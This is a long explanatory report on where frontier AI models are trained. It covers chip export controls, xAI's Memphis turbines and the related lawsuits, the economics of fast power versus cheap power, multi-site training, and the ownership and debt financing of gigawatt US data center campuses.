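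DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first export rule. One of Meta's clusters had twelve times as many chips. Pilz and colleagues have a matching system in their data but withhold identifying details of Chinese systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or been replaced with malware. DeepSeek showed that a company could train a strong model with few chips, but according to McGuire, it has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint.

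The United Arab Emirates produced two well-known models in 2023. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and its partners reportedly trained Jais, a model for Arabic and English, on Condor Galaxy 1 in Santa Clara, California. That machine used chips from Cerebras, an American company, so it didn't depend on Nvidia's supply. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud with up to 4,096 A100s. Amazon has data centers in many countries, so the use of its cloud doesn't show where the run took place. Both models came out before the October 2023 export rule, so the rule can't explain why their developers used American companies' machines.

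| Model | Released | Cluster or cloud | Location | Evidence for location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | August 2023 | Condor Galaxy 1 | Santa Clara, California | Stated, at second hand |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | Amazon's cloud | Not known | Unknown |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | Inferred |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | One of two Meta clusters | Campus not known | Unknown |
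| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | Eos-DFW | Probably Dallas–Fort Worth, Texas | Inferred |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Oracle's cloud | Campus not known | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Withheld | China, campus not public | Inferred, country only |

### Country shares from 2019 to March 2025

Because so many campuses are unknown, total computing power by country better shows where large runs could take place. Pilz and colleagues put China's share of the recorded total at about 20% at the start of 2019, about 40% at the start of 2022 and 15% in March 2025. They put the US share at about 70% at the start of 2019 and 75% in March 2025.

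In March 2025 the recorded systems came to 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. The American total is almost eight times the Chinese one in H100e, but five times going by the percentages, which compare speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. H100e use the fastest format each chip supports, up to 8-bit. Many older chips are no faster in 8-bit, so a country with more of them looks weaker in H100e. Pilz and colleagues say that training was only partly moving to 8-bit arithmetic at the time, and that developers seldom report which format they use, so either ratio could be closer to the real difference in training capacity.

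China's 40% share in early 2022 is doubtful. The dataset was small, and Pilz and colleagues say they can't tell whether the rise was real or a result of poor coverage. One machine, Sunway OceanLight, provided almost a third of the Chinese computing power they had recorded by the end of 2021, and they were unsure whether its processors should count as AI chips. Without OceanLight, China's share would have been roughly 31%.

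The decline in China's share after 2022 is easier to believe. The dataset's coverage of Chinese capacity rose from 13% in 2022 to 20% in 2024, measured against national totals from IDC, a market research firm. Growing secrecy therefore doesn't seem to explain the decline, even though China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. By IDC's figures, Chinese capacity nearly tripled from 2022 to 2024, but China's share shrank because capacity elsewhere, above all in the United States, grew even faster.

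### How much chip access explains

Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s in the year to October 2023, while sales were still allowed. Roughly 500,000 H100s were shipped worldwide in 2023, so China's purchases were around a fifth of the supply of top Nvidia chips. Before the controls, according to McGuire, China accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, although that includes chips for video games. If China had kept buying at this rate, it would probably have more than its recorded 15% of the world's AI computing power today, but the United States would still have most of it.

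This estimate may understate the effect of the controls, because Chinese demand could have grown as American demand did. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and he attributes the difference mainly to China's lack of chips. Nobody can observe how much Chinese companies would have built with enough chips, but the controls are clearly a major reason why China's best developers have had to train on smaller clusters since late 2023.

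Export controls can't explain why Europe and Japan had little AI computing capacity, because buyers there could import the H100 without a license throughout the shortage. The European Union's recorded total was one-seventeenth of the US total. Even if the dataset missed 80 to 90% of European capacity, the EU would have had 250,000 to 500,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as Meta or Microsoft alone. In May 2025, Epoch AI described Japan's role as marginal too.

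Europe and Japan lacked companies that placed orders of this size. American companies trained 18 of the 25 largest models known in March 2025. Chinese companies trained four, Mistral two, and Japanese companies none. The Saudi oil company Aramco trained the other one, on a cluster that Pilz and colleagues could not identify. Governments did not buy on this scale either. The most expensive public machines in the dataset, both American, cost about $600 million each, less than one of Meta's two clusters.

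The license requirement probably held back construction in the Gulf after October 2023, but judging by Jais, developers there were already willing to train in the United States when they were free to import chips. American developers could have taken their chips to Europe or Japan at any time, but mostly had no reason to as long as a 40 MW cluster fitted into their existing campuses. The first clusters above 100 MW began operating in 2024.

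## 2024 to 2025: the search for electricity that could be had quickly

Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI clusters roughly doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, because computing speed grew 2.5-fold a year while speed per watt improved only 1.34-fold. The leading system needed 13 MW in January 2019 and 300 MW in March 2025, enough for 250,000 American households. If the trend continues, the leading system in June 2030 will need 9 GW, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

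A cloud company could run GPT-3's 3.6 MW cluster, or a 40 MW one like Meta's, on a campus it already had. A cluster that needs several hundred megawatts usually requires a new grid connection, which can take longer than installing the chips. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes, without trying to prove it, that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Its central idea is "speed-to-power", or how soon a site can get the electricity it needs.

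Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments before each final run. Training runs also grew longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the same machine could produce a larger model. Companies therefore wanted huge sites for experiments and for serving users, as well as for individual training runs. But few developers had access to the largest cluster, and a newcomer without a campus still had to find power.

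### A disused factory in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was such a newcomer. It had rented Oracle's machines for Grok-2, but for its next models it built its own cluster, Colossus, in a vacant Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI chose the site only in June 2024. On 2 September, Musk announced that 100,000 H100s had come online over the weekend, and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish". The company doubled the cluster in about 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*.

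The 122-day figure comes from the companies that did the work. Counting back from 1 September gives a start date of 2 May, a month before the reported choice of site, so Musk's count may include some preparation. The completion date is also unclear, because other accounts say the data center began operating in June or July, perhaps with only some of its chips. Nvidia repeats the 122-day figure and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. Even if the true total was a month or two longer, xAI built Colossus unusually fast, and starting with a finished building surely helped.

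By March 2025 Colossus had 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the newer H200s. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $7 billion. The grid could not immediately supply enough power for them. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that serves the region, approved more than 100 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. In the meantime xAI brought in gas turbines and built a gas main to supply them. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) shows that the turbines were already running in August 2024, when xAI still expected to switch to grid power.

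xAI's Memphis turbines had no air permit, and the county health department said they didn't need one. Officials cited an exemption for equipment that operates for up to 364 days. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied that no such exemption exists for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI operated as many as 35 turbines and applied for permits about six months after starting them. In July 2025 the county allowed it to run 15, according to *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025).

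The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supported the permit, called the 15 turbines an emergency backup and credited the city's "renowned business-friendly regulatory environment". The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the permit, said in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that the turbines would pollute "for the foreseeable future" and that the county had ignored the unpermitted turbines still on site. Both accounts suggest that local regulators' tolerance helped xAI start early, but they don't show that xAI chose Memphis for that reason, since the city also offered an empty factory with a gas supply and a large utility nearby.

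xAI built Colossus to train Grok-3, according to Fortune's 2024 report. Nvidia later said that xAI was using the cluster to train its Grok models, without singling out Grok-3. These statements make Memphis at least a strong inference for Grok-3's location. The cluster has since gained another user. In May 2026 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to let Anthropic use Colossus 1, as the Memphis cluster is now known, to serve subscribers to its Claude assistants. Çakmak (2026), in *SpaceX to give Anthropic access to Colossus AI data center*, puts the site at more than 220,000 chips. Most of the computing at a site built for training may eventually go to inference.

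### Turbines across the state line

xAI used the same approach on a larger scale for Colossus 2, its next data center in Memphis. It put the power plant on a former Duke Energy site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would be exempt from permits because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that xAI relied on this view in court.

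The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. According to Stan, its complaint lists at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, which could emit roughly 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reported, based on correspondence with regulators, that xAI had installed 59 turbines without federal permits, at least 57 of them in Mississippi. Many people living nearby are Black, and these communities already have high estimated rates of lung disease.

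Federal agencies took conflicting positions on the case. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency restated its longstanding policy that such turbines need permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. But the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit, arguing that the turbines support a model the military uses. Judge Debra M. Brown rejected this request in October, and the department then filed a new claim to end the case (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

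On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that Mississippi's assurance did not bind the court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, she had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction. Strebig (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* that a separate agreement with the state requires xAI to remove its temporary turbines by July 2027.

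Permanent equipment took longer to arrive. Mississippi approved a 41-turbine plant in March 2026, three weeks after the state's only public hearing on it, and upheld the permit in November. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026), TVA had connected Colossus 2 to the grid by 1 December. The data center had begun operating in January, so on-site generation let xAI run it for about ten months before the grid connection. Musk says the connection will add almost a gigawatt, but TVA has not confirmed this.

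### Why the grid is slow

A company that wants several hundred megawatts has to ask the local utility for a connection. The utility's engineers check whether the existing power plants, lines and transformers could serve the new customer when demand is highest. If they couldn't, the utility has to build more before it can promise a full supply. A new line may need permits and land from many owners, so connecting a data center can take longer than building it.

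New power plants also face lengthening queues to join the American grid, and 95% of the plants waiting are renewable energy and storage projects, according to the consultancy Deloitte. A region can also have enough power plants but too few lines to carry their output, which grid operators call congestion. Operators then have to run expensive plants near customers while cheaper ones elsewhere stand partly idle, as Works in Progress explains. A plant near the site doesn't guarantee a quick connection either. Colossus is near a 1.1 GW gas plant, as Lockwood notes, but xAI still needed its own turbines.

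Data centers are increasing electricity demand faster than some regions can add supply. *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* (Mural, Pherwani and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that American data centers will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. The increase equals 17 to 46 GW of constant demand. Where capacity runs short, companies delay projects, buy directly from private power producers or install many small gas generators, which are less efficient.

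Small generators are attractive because large ones are scarce. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. The turbines in the NAACP's complaint average 18 MW, small enough to move by trailer. A company that can't get one large turbine can get dozens of these instead, but it needs spares in case some fail because it has no grid power as backup.

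Off-grid plants can also get permits faster. Reuters reports that local authorities often approve them for data centers in weeks or months, while plants that connect to the grid typically need years of environmental studies and hearings. On-site generation is usually temporary or becomes a backup. Epoch AI expects almost every data center that starts with its own power to connect to the grid eventually.

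### Cheap power or early power

A rough annual budget for a site with 1 GW of IT power shows why companies will pay more for electricity to get it sooner. Epoch AI's cost model puts such a site at $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for the buildings, land and utility works. Suppose the owner writes off the computers evenly over five years and the rest over fifteen:

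Capital = $26B ÷ 5 + $12B ÷ 15 = $6.0B a year

Suppose also that cooling and other overhead add 30% to the power of the computers, midway between Epoch's figures for hyperscalers and other operators, and that the site uses 70% of its capacity on average. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity bill is:

Electricity = 1,000 MW × 1.3 × 0.7 × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $0.48B a year

Electricity therefore makes up about 7% of the two costs combined. The $60 price is an assumption, and actual prices differ by region and contract. The table shows how the result changes with the price and the other uncertain assumptions.

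| Assumption changed | Capital per year | Electricity per year | Electricity's share | Capital cost of one idle month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.0B | $0.48B | 7% | $0.50B |
| Electricity at $90 per MWh | $6.0B | $0.72B | 11% | $0.50B |
| Electricity at $120 per MWh | $6.0B | $0.96B | 14% | $0.50B |
| Computers last three years | $9.5B | $0.48B | 5% | $0.79B |
| Computers last eight years | $4.1B | $0.48B | 11% | $0.34B |
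| 8% interest on the full $38B | $9.0B | $0.48B | 5% | $0.75B |

A month of idle capital costs about as much as a year of electricity. An owner that waited a month for electricity at half the price would need about two years of savings to recover the loss. Paying $120 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 adds $0.48 billion over a year, so expensive on-site power pays for itself if it brings the opening forward by a little over a month. To avoid a full year of idleness, the owner could pay about $750 per megawatt-hour above the grid price during that year and still break even.

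The same arithmetic fits xAI's behavior in Memphis. Its $7 billion of hardware, written off over five years, cost about $117 million a month, while electricity cost about $9 million a month, assuming 300 MW at 70% use and $60 per megawatt-hour. This gave xAI a strong financial reason to run turbines rather than leave the chips idle. Colossus 2 reached 200 MW in about six months, compared with around 15 months for the large clusters of Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, according to SemiAnalysis estimates in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. If the 200 MW is IT power, the nine-month lead is worth about $0.9 billion in capital costs.

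Even the threatened fines look smaller than the cost of leaving the computers idle. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the 27 turbines in its complaint counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $100 million a month. The turbines' 495 MW could run at most about 380 MW of computers, which would cost about $190 million a month to leave idle. A court could find several violations per turbine, which would raise the maximum fine above that cost, but it could also set the penalty far below the maximum. An injunction would be a greater threat because it could stop the computers as well.

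This argument assumes that the owner already has the chips and that they lose value even when switched off. A company that knows its power will be late can try to postpone delivery of its chips or install them elsewhere. If it succeeds, only the $12 billion of construction stands idle, which costs about $67 million a month. Halving the electricity price would save about $20 million a month and so make up for a one-month wait in less than four months. Cheap power would then be a serious alternative to early power, unless the delay also lost the company customers or put it behind competitors in developing the next model.

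The budget leaves out costs such as staff, maintenance, taxes and lost revenue. Lost revenue could easily be the largest for a company with more customers than computing capacity, but outsiders can't measure it reliably. Epoch's model also uses the same cost per watt for every site, although chip prices, wages and tax breaks vary. Omitted costs that grow during a delay strengthen the case for getting power early. Electricity prices still matter when a company chooses between sites that would be ready at the same time, as they did when Google and Microsoft picked places with good wind power.

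### One training run on several campuses

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run across several sites. Google reported doing this for Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023, and OpenAI for GPT-4.5 in 2025. Neither company appears to have publicly named the campuses. Pilz and colleagues expect multi-site training to become more common as power becomes harder to find.

In the simplest version, each campus holds a full copy of the model. The campuses divide each batch of text, and each uses its share to calculate how to change the weights. They then exchange and average their results and all apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. Chips that share the work of a single layer are all on the same campus.

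The time lost to exchanging data between campuses depends mostly on the capacity of the cable. Suppose a model with one trillion weights is trained on two campuses. At two bytes per weight, each campus has to send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, after every batch. This takes 1.6 seconds over a connection of 10 terabits per second. If the chips calculate for 20 seconds per batch and then wait for the exchange, they lose 7% of their time. With a connection of 1 terabit per second, the exchange takes 16 seconds and they lose 44%. Distance hardly matters, because even 1,000 km of fiber adds only 5 milliseconds.

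Developers can reduce these losses. Software can send the results for one part of the model while the chips are still calculating the next. Each campus can also process many batches by itself before the campuses average their copies of the model. With an exchange every 50 batches, they would lose less than 2% of the time, even over the slower connection. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more computation to reach the same quality. Google and OpenAI have not disclosed how much efficiency they lost in practice.

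Some inefficiency can be worth accepting if it gets a developer power sooner. A 5% loss at the 1 GW site wastes about $0.32 billion a year in capital and electricity, equal to the cost of leaving the site's capital idle for 20 days. Four 250 MW campuses, each served by a different utility, may well be ready months before a single 1 GW campus.

Training across several campuses makes a run less dependent on any one location, but each campus still needs enough power for tens of thousands of chips and a high-capacity fiber connection. The campuses' chips also need to be similar in speed, or the faster campus will have to wait for the slower one. Every campus holds a complete copy of the weights, so there are more sites from which they could be stolen. It is technically possible for the campuses to be in different countries, so a developer might keep most of a run at home and place abroad only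 what it lacks the capacity to run domestically.

### American limits and Chinese power plants

Some American organizations worry that scarce electricity will push AI computing abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that the growth in AI's worldwide power demand will equal 60% to 330% of the growth in American electricity generation. Other industries also need more electricity, and much of the new American supply is solar and wind, which can't run a data center around the clock without storage or backup. The institute concludes that if these trends continue, most new AI data center capacity will have to be built outside the United States.

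China is adding generation much faster than the United States. In a policy paper, Anthropic says that China brought more than 400 GW onto its grid in one year, while the United States added several dozen. Anthropic was arguing for faster permits and access to federal land, which would benefit it. The figures are also for maximum capacity, and much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum. China's lead is substantial even after a large discount for this.

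The main objection to the institute's forecast is that past growth in American supply is a poor guide to what AI companies can obtain. Electricity demand in the United States had barely grown for more than a decade, so power companies had little reason to build. AI developers can pay far more for electricity than most customers because it is a small part of their costs. To avoid a year's delay at a 1 GW site, a developer could spend $6 billion on extra power equipment, half the construction cost of the campus.

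High bids have produced some new supply. Reuters counts scores of off-grid power plants for data centers proposed or under construction across the country. SpaceX has started making its own turbine blades to speed up generator production, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. But a company that pays more for an existing turbine may only be taking it from another buyer, and new factories and transmission lines take years. In the short run, high prices are more likely to help a few rich developers than to end the shortage.

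A few dozen new gigawatts a year would be enough for many sites the size of Colossus if the power were available where and when developers needed it. Developers mainly lack connections and equipment, which are also in short supply in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, finds that American data center projects still move faster than those in most other countries, although grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming greater obstacles.

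China's abundant electricity has done little to attract American developers, because US export controls keep the best chips out of the country. Chinese developers have had the power but not enough chips. A country that can supply electricity quickly can attract frontier training only if developers can also bring their chips there.

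## 2025 to 2026: gigawatt campuses in the United States and who paid for them

At the end of November 2026, the five largest known AI data centers were all in the United States, and two of them had more than a gigawatt of IT power. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five together had 4.4 GW, over a quarter of the 15.7 GW at the 99 sites in its database. Texas had 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia had seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa had four each.

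| Campus | State | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power | H100e | Models tied to the campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | Unknown |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Claude in general, no model named |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | GPT-5.5 (stated), GPT-6 Astra (inferred) |
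| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | Unknown |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | Unknown |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 369 MW | 446,000 | Unknown |
| Colossus 1 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 340 MW | 276,000 | Grok-3 (inferred) |

The last two rows use figures from June and July, and some sites missing from the table are probably larger. The order at the top changes quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2, with 946 MW, second.

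Some of the newest figures are forecasts for dates that have passed. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) forecasts that the site would reach 676 MW on 30 November, when two gas plants should be fully running. The last direct evidence, an infrared drone video from 31 August, shows heat from the roof vents of four of the six buildings beside one plant and supports a figure of only 471 MW. At Abilene, Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) assumes that the other two followed by 1 November, at the pace of the earlier ones. If both sites missed these dates, Fairwater Atlanta would rank third instead of fifth.

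New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium2 chips. Amazon expected to get more computing from the same electricity with many simple chips than with fewer powerful ones, according to The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. Trainium2 did outperform the Nvidia chips Amazon could first compare it with on this measure. New Carlisle has about 790 H100e per megawatt, while Colossus 1 had about 720 in early 2025, based on Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). But Abilene's newer Nvidia chips reach about 1,240.

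### Which models came from which campus

"Unknown" in the table means only that the evidence about the campus is inconclusive. A developer may have named a site elsewhere, such as in the system card it publishes with a new model.

OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, and it reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra there too, on more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that one Abilene building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and that only two were working until about 23 May 2026. OpenAI released Astra in early September. If the run lasted 90 to 120 days, and further training and tests followed, it may have begun before the third and fourth buildings opened. In that case, it would have needed every working chip at Abilene, and perhaps some at another site.

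Most of OpenAI's computing capacity was outside Abilene. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the company's disclosed total power capacity to about 1.7 million H100e, apparently for the end of 2025. Abilene had 255,000 H100e at that time, or 15% of the total.

Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses are the most obvious alternatives to Abilene. Epoch AI rates it only as likely that both provide OpenAI with training capacity (*Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, 2026; *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, 2026). Microsoft has linked the campuses, which are about 700 miles apart, so that they can work on the same model. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company speaker says that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". Together the campuses have 1.2 million H100e, more than Abilene.

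The Fairwater campuses also serve other users and have room for many training runs at once. ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Mistral and xAI among the customers, and Microsoft plans to train its own models there. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The campus has since doubled its capacity.

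Anthropic is the only user of New Carlisle. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* reports that Amazon has dedicated all of the nearly 500,000 chips in the campus's first seven buildings to training and running Claude. Some of Claude's training therefore takes place in Indiana, but the article doesn't identify a model. New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, Amazon's group of sites for Anthropic, which had a million Trainium2 chips in October 2025, so about half of them were elsewhere. Albergotti's (2025) *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* reports that the project extends to Mississippi and Pennsylvania, according to a person familiar with it, and that most of the chips do inference.

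Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) and *Amazon Ridgeland* (2026) rate Anthropic's use of these Mississippi sites as speculative. Anthropic also began using all of Colossus 1 around June 2026, and part of Colossus 2. We can infer that recent Claude models were trained at Project Rainier, but we don't know at which campus.

xAI's models have two candidate sites, both in Memphis. Grok-3 fits Colossus 1, since workers only began clearing land for Colossus 2 at the end of February 2025, after the model's release. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first cluster there, of about 110,000 chips, to October 2025. Other accounts have the site starting in January 2026. Later Grok models could come from either campus, so Memphis is a better inference than one particular building.

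Meta built Prometheus to train and serve its models, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. By January 2026 it had 368 MW, enough for any model Meta trained that year. But Meta also had the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s at a campus in Temple, Texas, so capacity alone doesn't show which site it used for training.

Google's training runs are the hardest to locate because its capacity is widely spread. In June 2026 Epoch AI linked 17 American sites to Google DeepMind, some of them still under construction. The largest, at Pryor in the Oklahoma county where Google opened its 2022 hub, had about 310,000 H100e, and at least six others had more than 100,000. A recent Gemini model could have been trained at any of these sites, or at several at once, since Google has split training runs between campuses before.

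### What Abilene and New Carlisle offered

Abilene's 200 MW substation dates from 2022, two years before workers began clearing land for the first two buildings of the AI campus. After an expansion in 2024, it could supply both buildings, but the 1 GW substation for the rest of the campus was still unfinished in January 2026. The site also has its own gas plant, and its grid power includes local wind, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

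When the first buildings opened, Chase Lochmiller, who runs Crusoe, the company that built the campus, called it a defining challenge "to energize AI infrastructure at the scale needed" (Oladimeji, 2025, *Crusoe's Abilene Data Center Campus id Officially Live*). He was describing the industry's problem rather than the choice of Abilene, but the substation's history suggests that electricity decided the location too.

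At New Carlisle, Amazon found 1,200 contiguous acres of farmland. It plans about 30 buildings there and wants to connect all their chips into "one giant machine", according to OODA Loop's *At Amazon’s Biggest Data Center, Everything Is Supersized for A.I*. A single large plot suits that design better than scattered ones.

Accounts of the opening also emphasize speed. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that construction started in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) gives a longer period, from the first land clearing in February 2024 to seven working buildings in about June 2025. Converge Digest attributes the speed to extensive collaboration. That collaboration helps explain how Amazon could build quickly in Indiana, but it is weaker evidence of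 why Amazon chose Indiana over other states with cheap farmland.

The other companies gave similar reasons or reused sites they already had. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Microsoft said it had spread the Fairwater network over several regions to get enough power. Its Wisconsin campus stands on land once intended for the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, according to Baxtel. Meta had been in New Albany, Ohio, since 2017. To add capacity there faster, it put chips in aluminum-framed tents and leased buildings from other companies.

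*Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, by measuredai, notes that Meta and Google both fall under a local utility tariff that makes large customers pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Meta therefore didn't get especially lenient terms for electricity in Ohio. Both companies kept building, which fits the earlier calculation that electricity is a small part of a campus's cost.

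### Owners, landlords and tenants

At Abilene, Lancium owns the land, Crusoe develops the campus, and Oracle buys and operates the computers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. OpenAI uses the computers and did not have to buy the gigawatt-scale campus that houses them.

Abilene is the first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion venture of OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX. Oracle is to own the hardware at most of Stargate's American sites, but SoftBank will own it in Milam County, Texas, and in Ohio. Microsoft owns the chips at Fairwater Atlanta and rents the buildings from QTS, a data center company. SpaceXAI owns its chips and now rents all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

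These arrangements separate the choice of site from the training of the model. An AI developer that owned everything would have to raise tens of billions of dollars before starting. A tenant can pay from later revenue but has to take a site that some owner is willing to finance. The owner will want a tenant that can pay for years and a building that someone else would rent if the tenant failed.

### From cash to borrowed money

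For years, the largest cloud companies paid for their data centers from the cash their businesses produced. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined $413 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's average forecast for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. FactSet (2026), which also counted Oracle, expected the companies to spend more than $690 billion in their 2026 fiscal years. These totals cover whole companies, so they include spending on sites outside the United States.

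Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the same five companies from spring 2023 to early 2026. Capital spending grew by about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment, grew by about 23%. If these trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed this point and Amazon was reaching it, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, would reach it in early 2027 and Microsoft in the second half of 2028.

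The calculation only extends past growth. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date moves the crossing to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and correcting for seasonal swings delays it by about a quarter. All five companies are still profitable. If a company buys $100 of equipment that lasts five years, it pays $100 in cash at once but subtracts only $20 a year from its profits. Epoch's measure also leaves out most of the cost of new leases, because a company pays little when it signs one. Capital spending therefore understates a company's future obligations.

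Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, but only $1.2 billion was left after capital spending. Some companies raised money before they had so little left. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Meta may have gone further by bringing in a majority owner for Hyperion, its campus under construction in Louisiana. TensorFeed, an aggregator and a weak source, describes Hyperion as a $27 billion joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl holds 80%.

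### How Anthropic rents a gigawatt

In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with those plans. Most of it pays for chips and the rest for buildings.

Investors led by Apollo committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction, borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the amount they have lent never far exceeds the value of the chips they could claim.

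Most lenders have further protection from Broadcom, a chip company that benefits when Google deploys more TPUs. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Of the protected debt, $24 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The difference on $24 billion is $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise could be worth at most that much on this part of the debt, because the protected lenders also get repaid first, which lowers the rate they accept.

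The lease is a very large commitment for Anthropic. Suppose it has to repay the whole $34.5 billion in five equal annual payments at 6% interest, roughly the average rate:

Annual payment = $34.5B × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $8.2B

That is nearly all of Anthropic's annualized revenue in November 2025, but only about a sixth of the $47 billion it had reached by May 2026. The lenders were betting on fast growth, even though the actual payments will follow a different schedule and the chips may still be worth something after five years.

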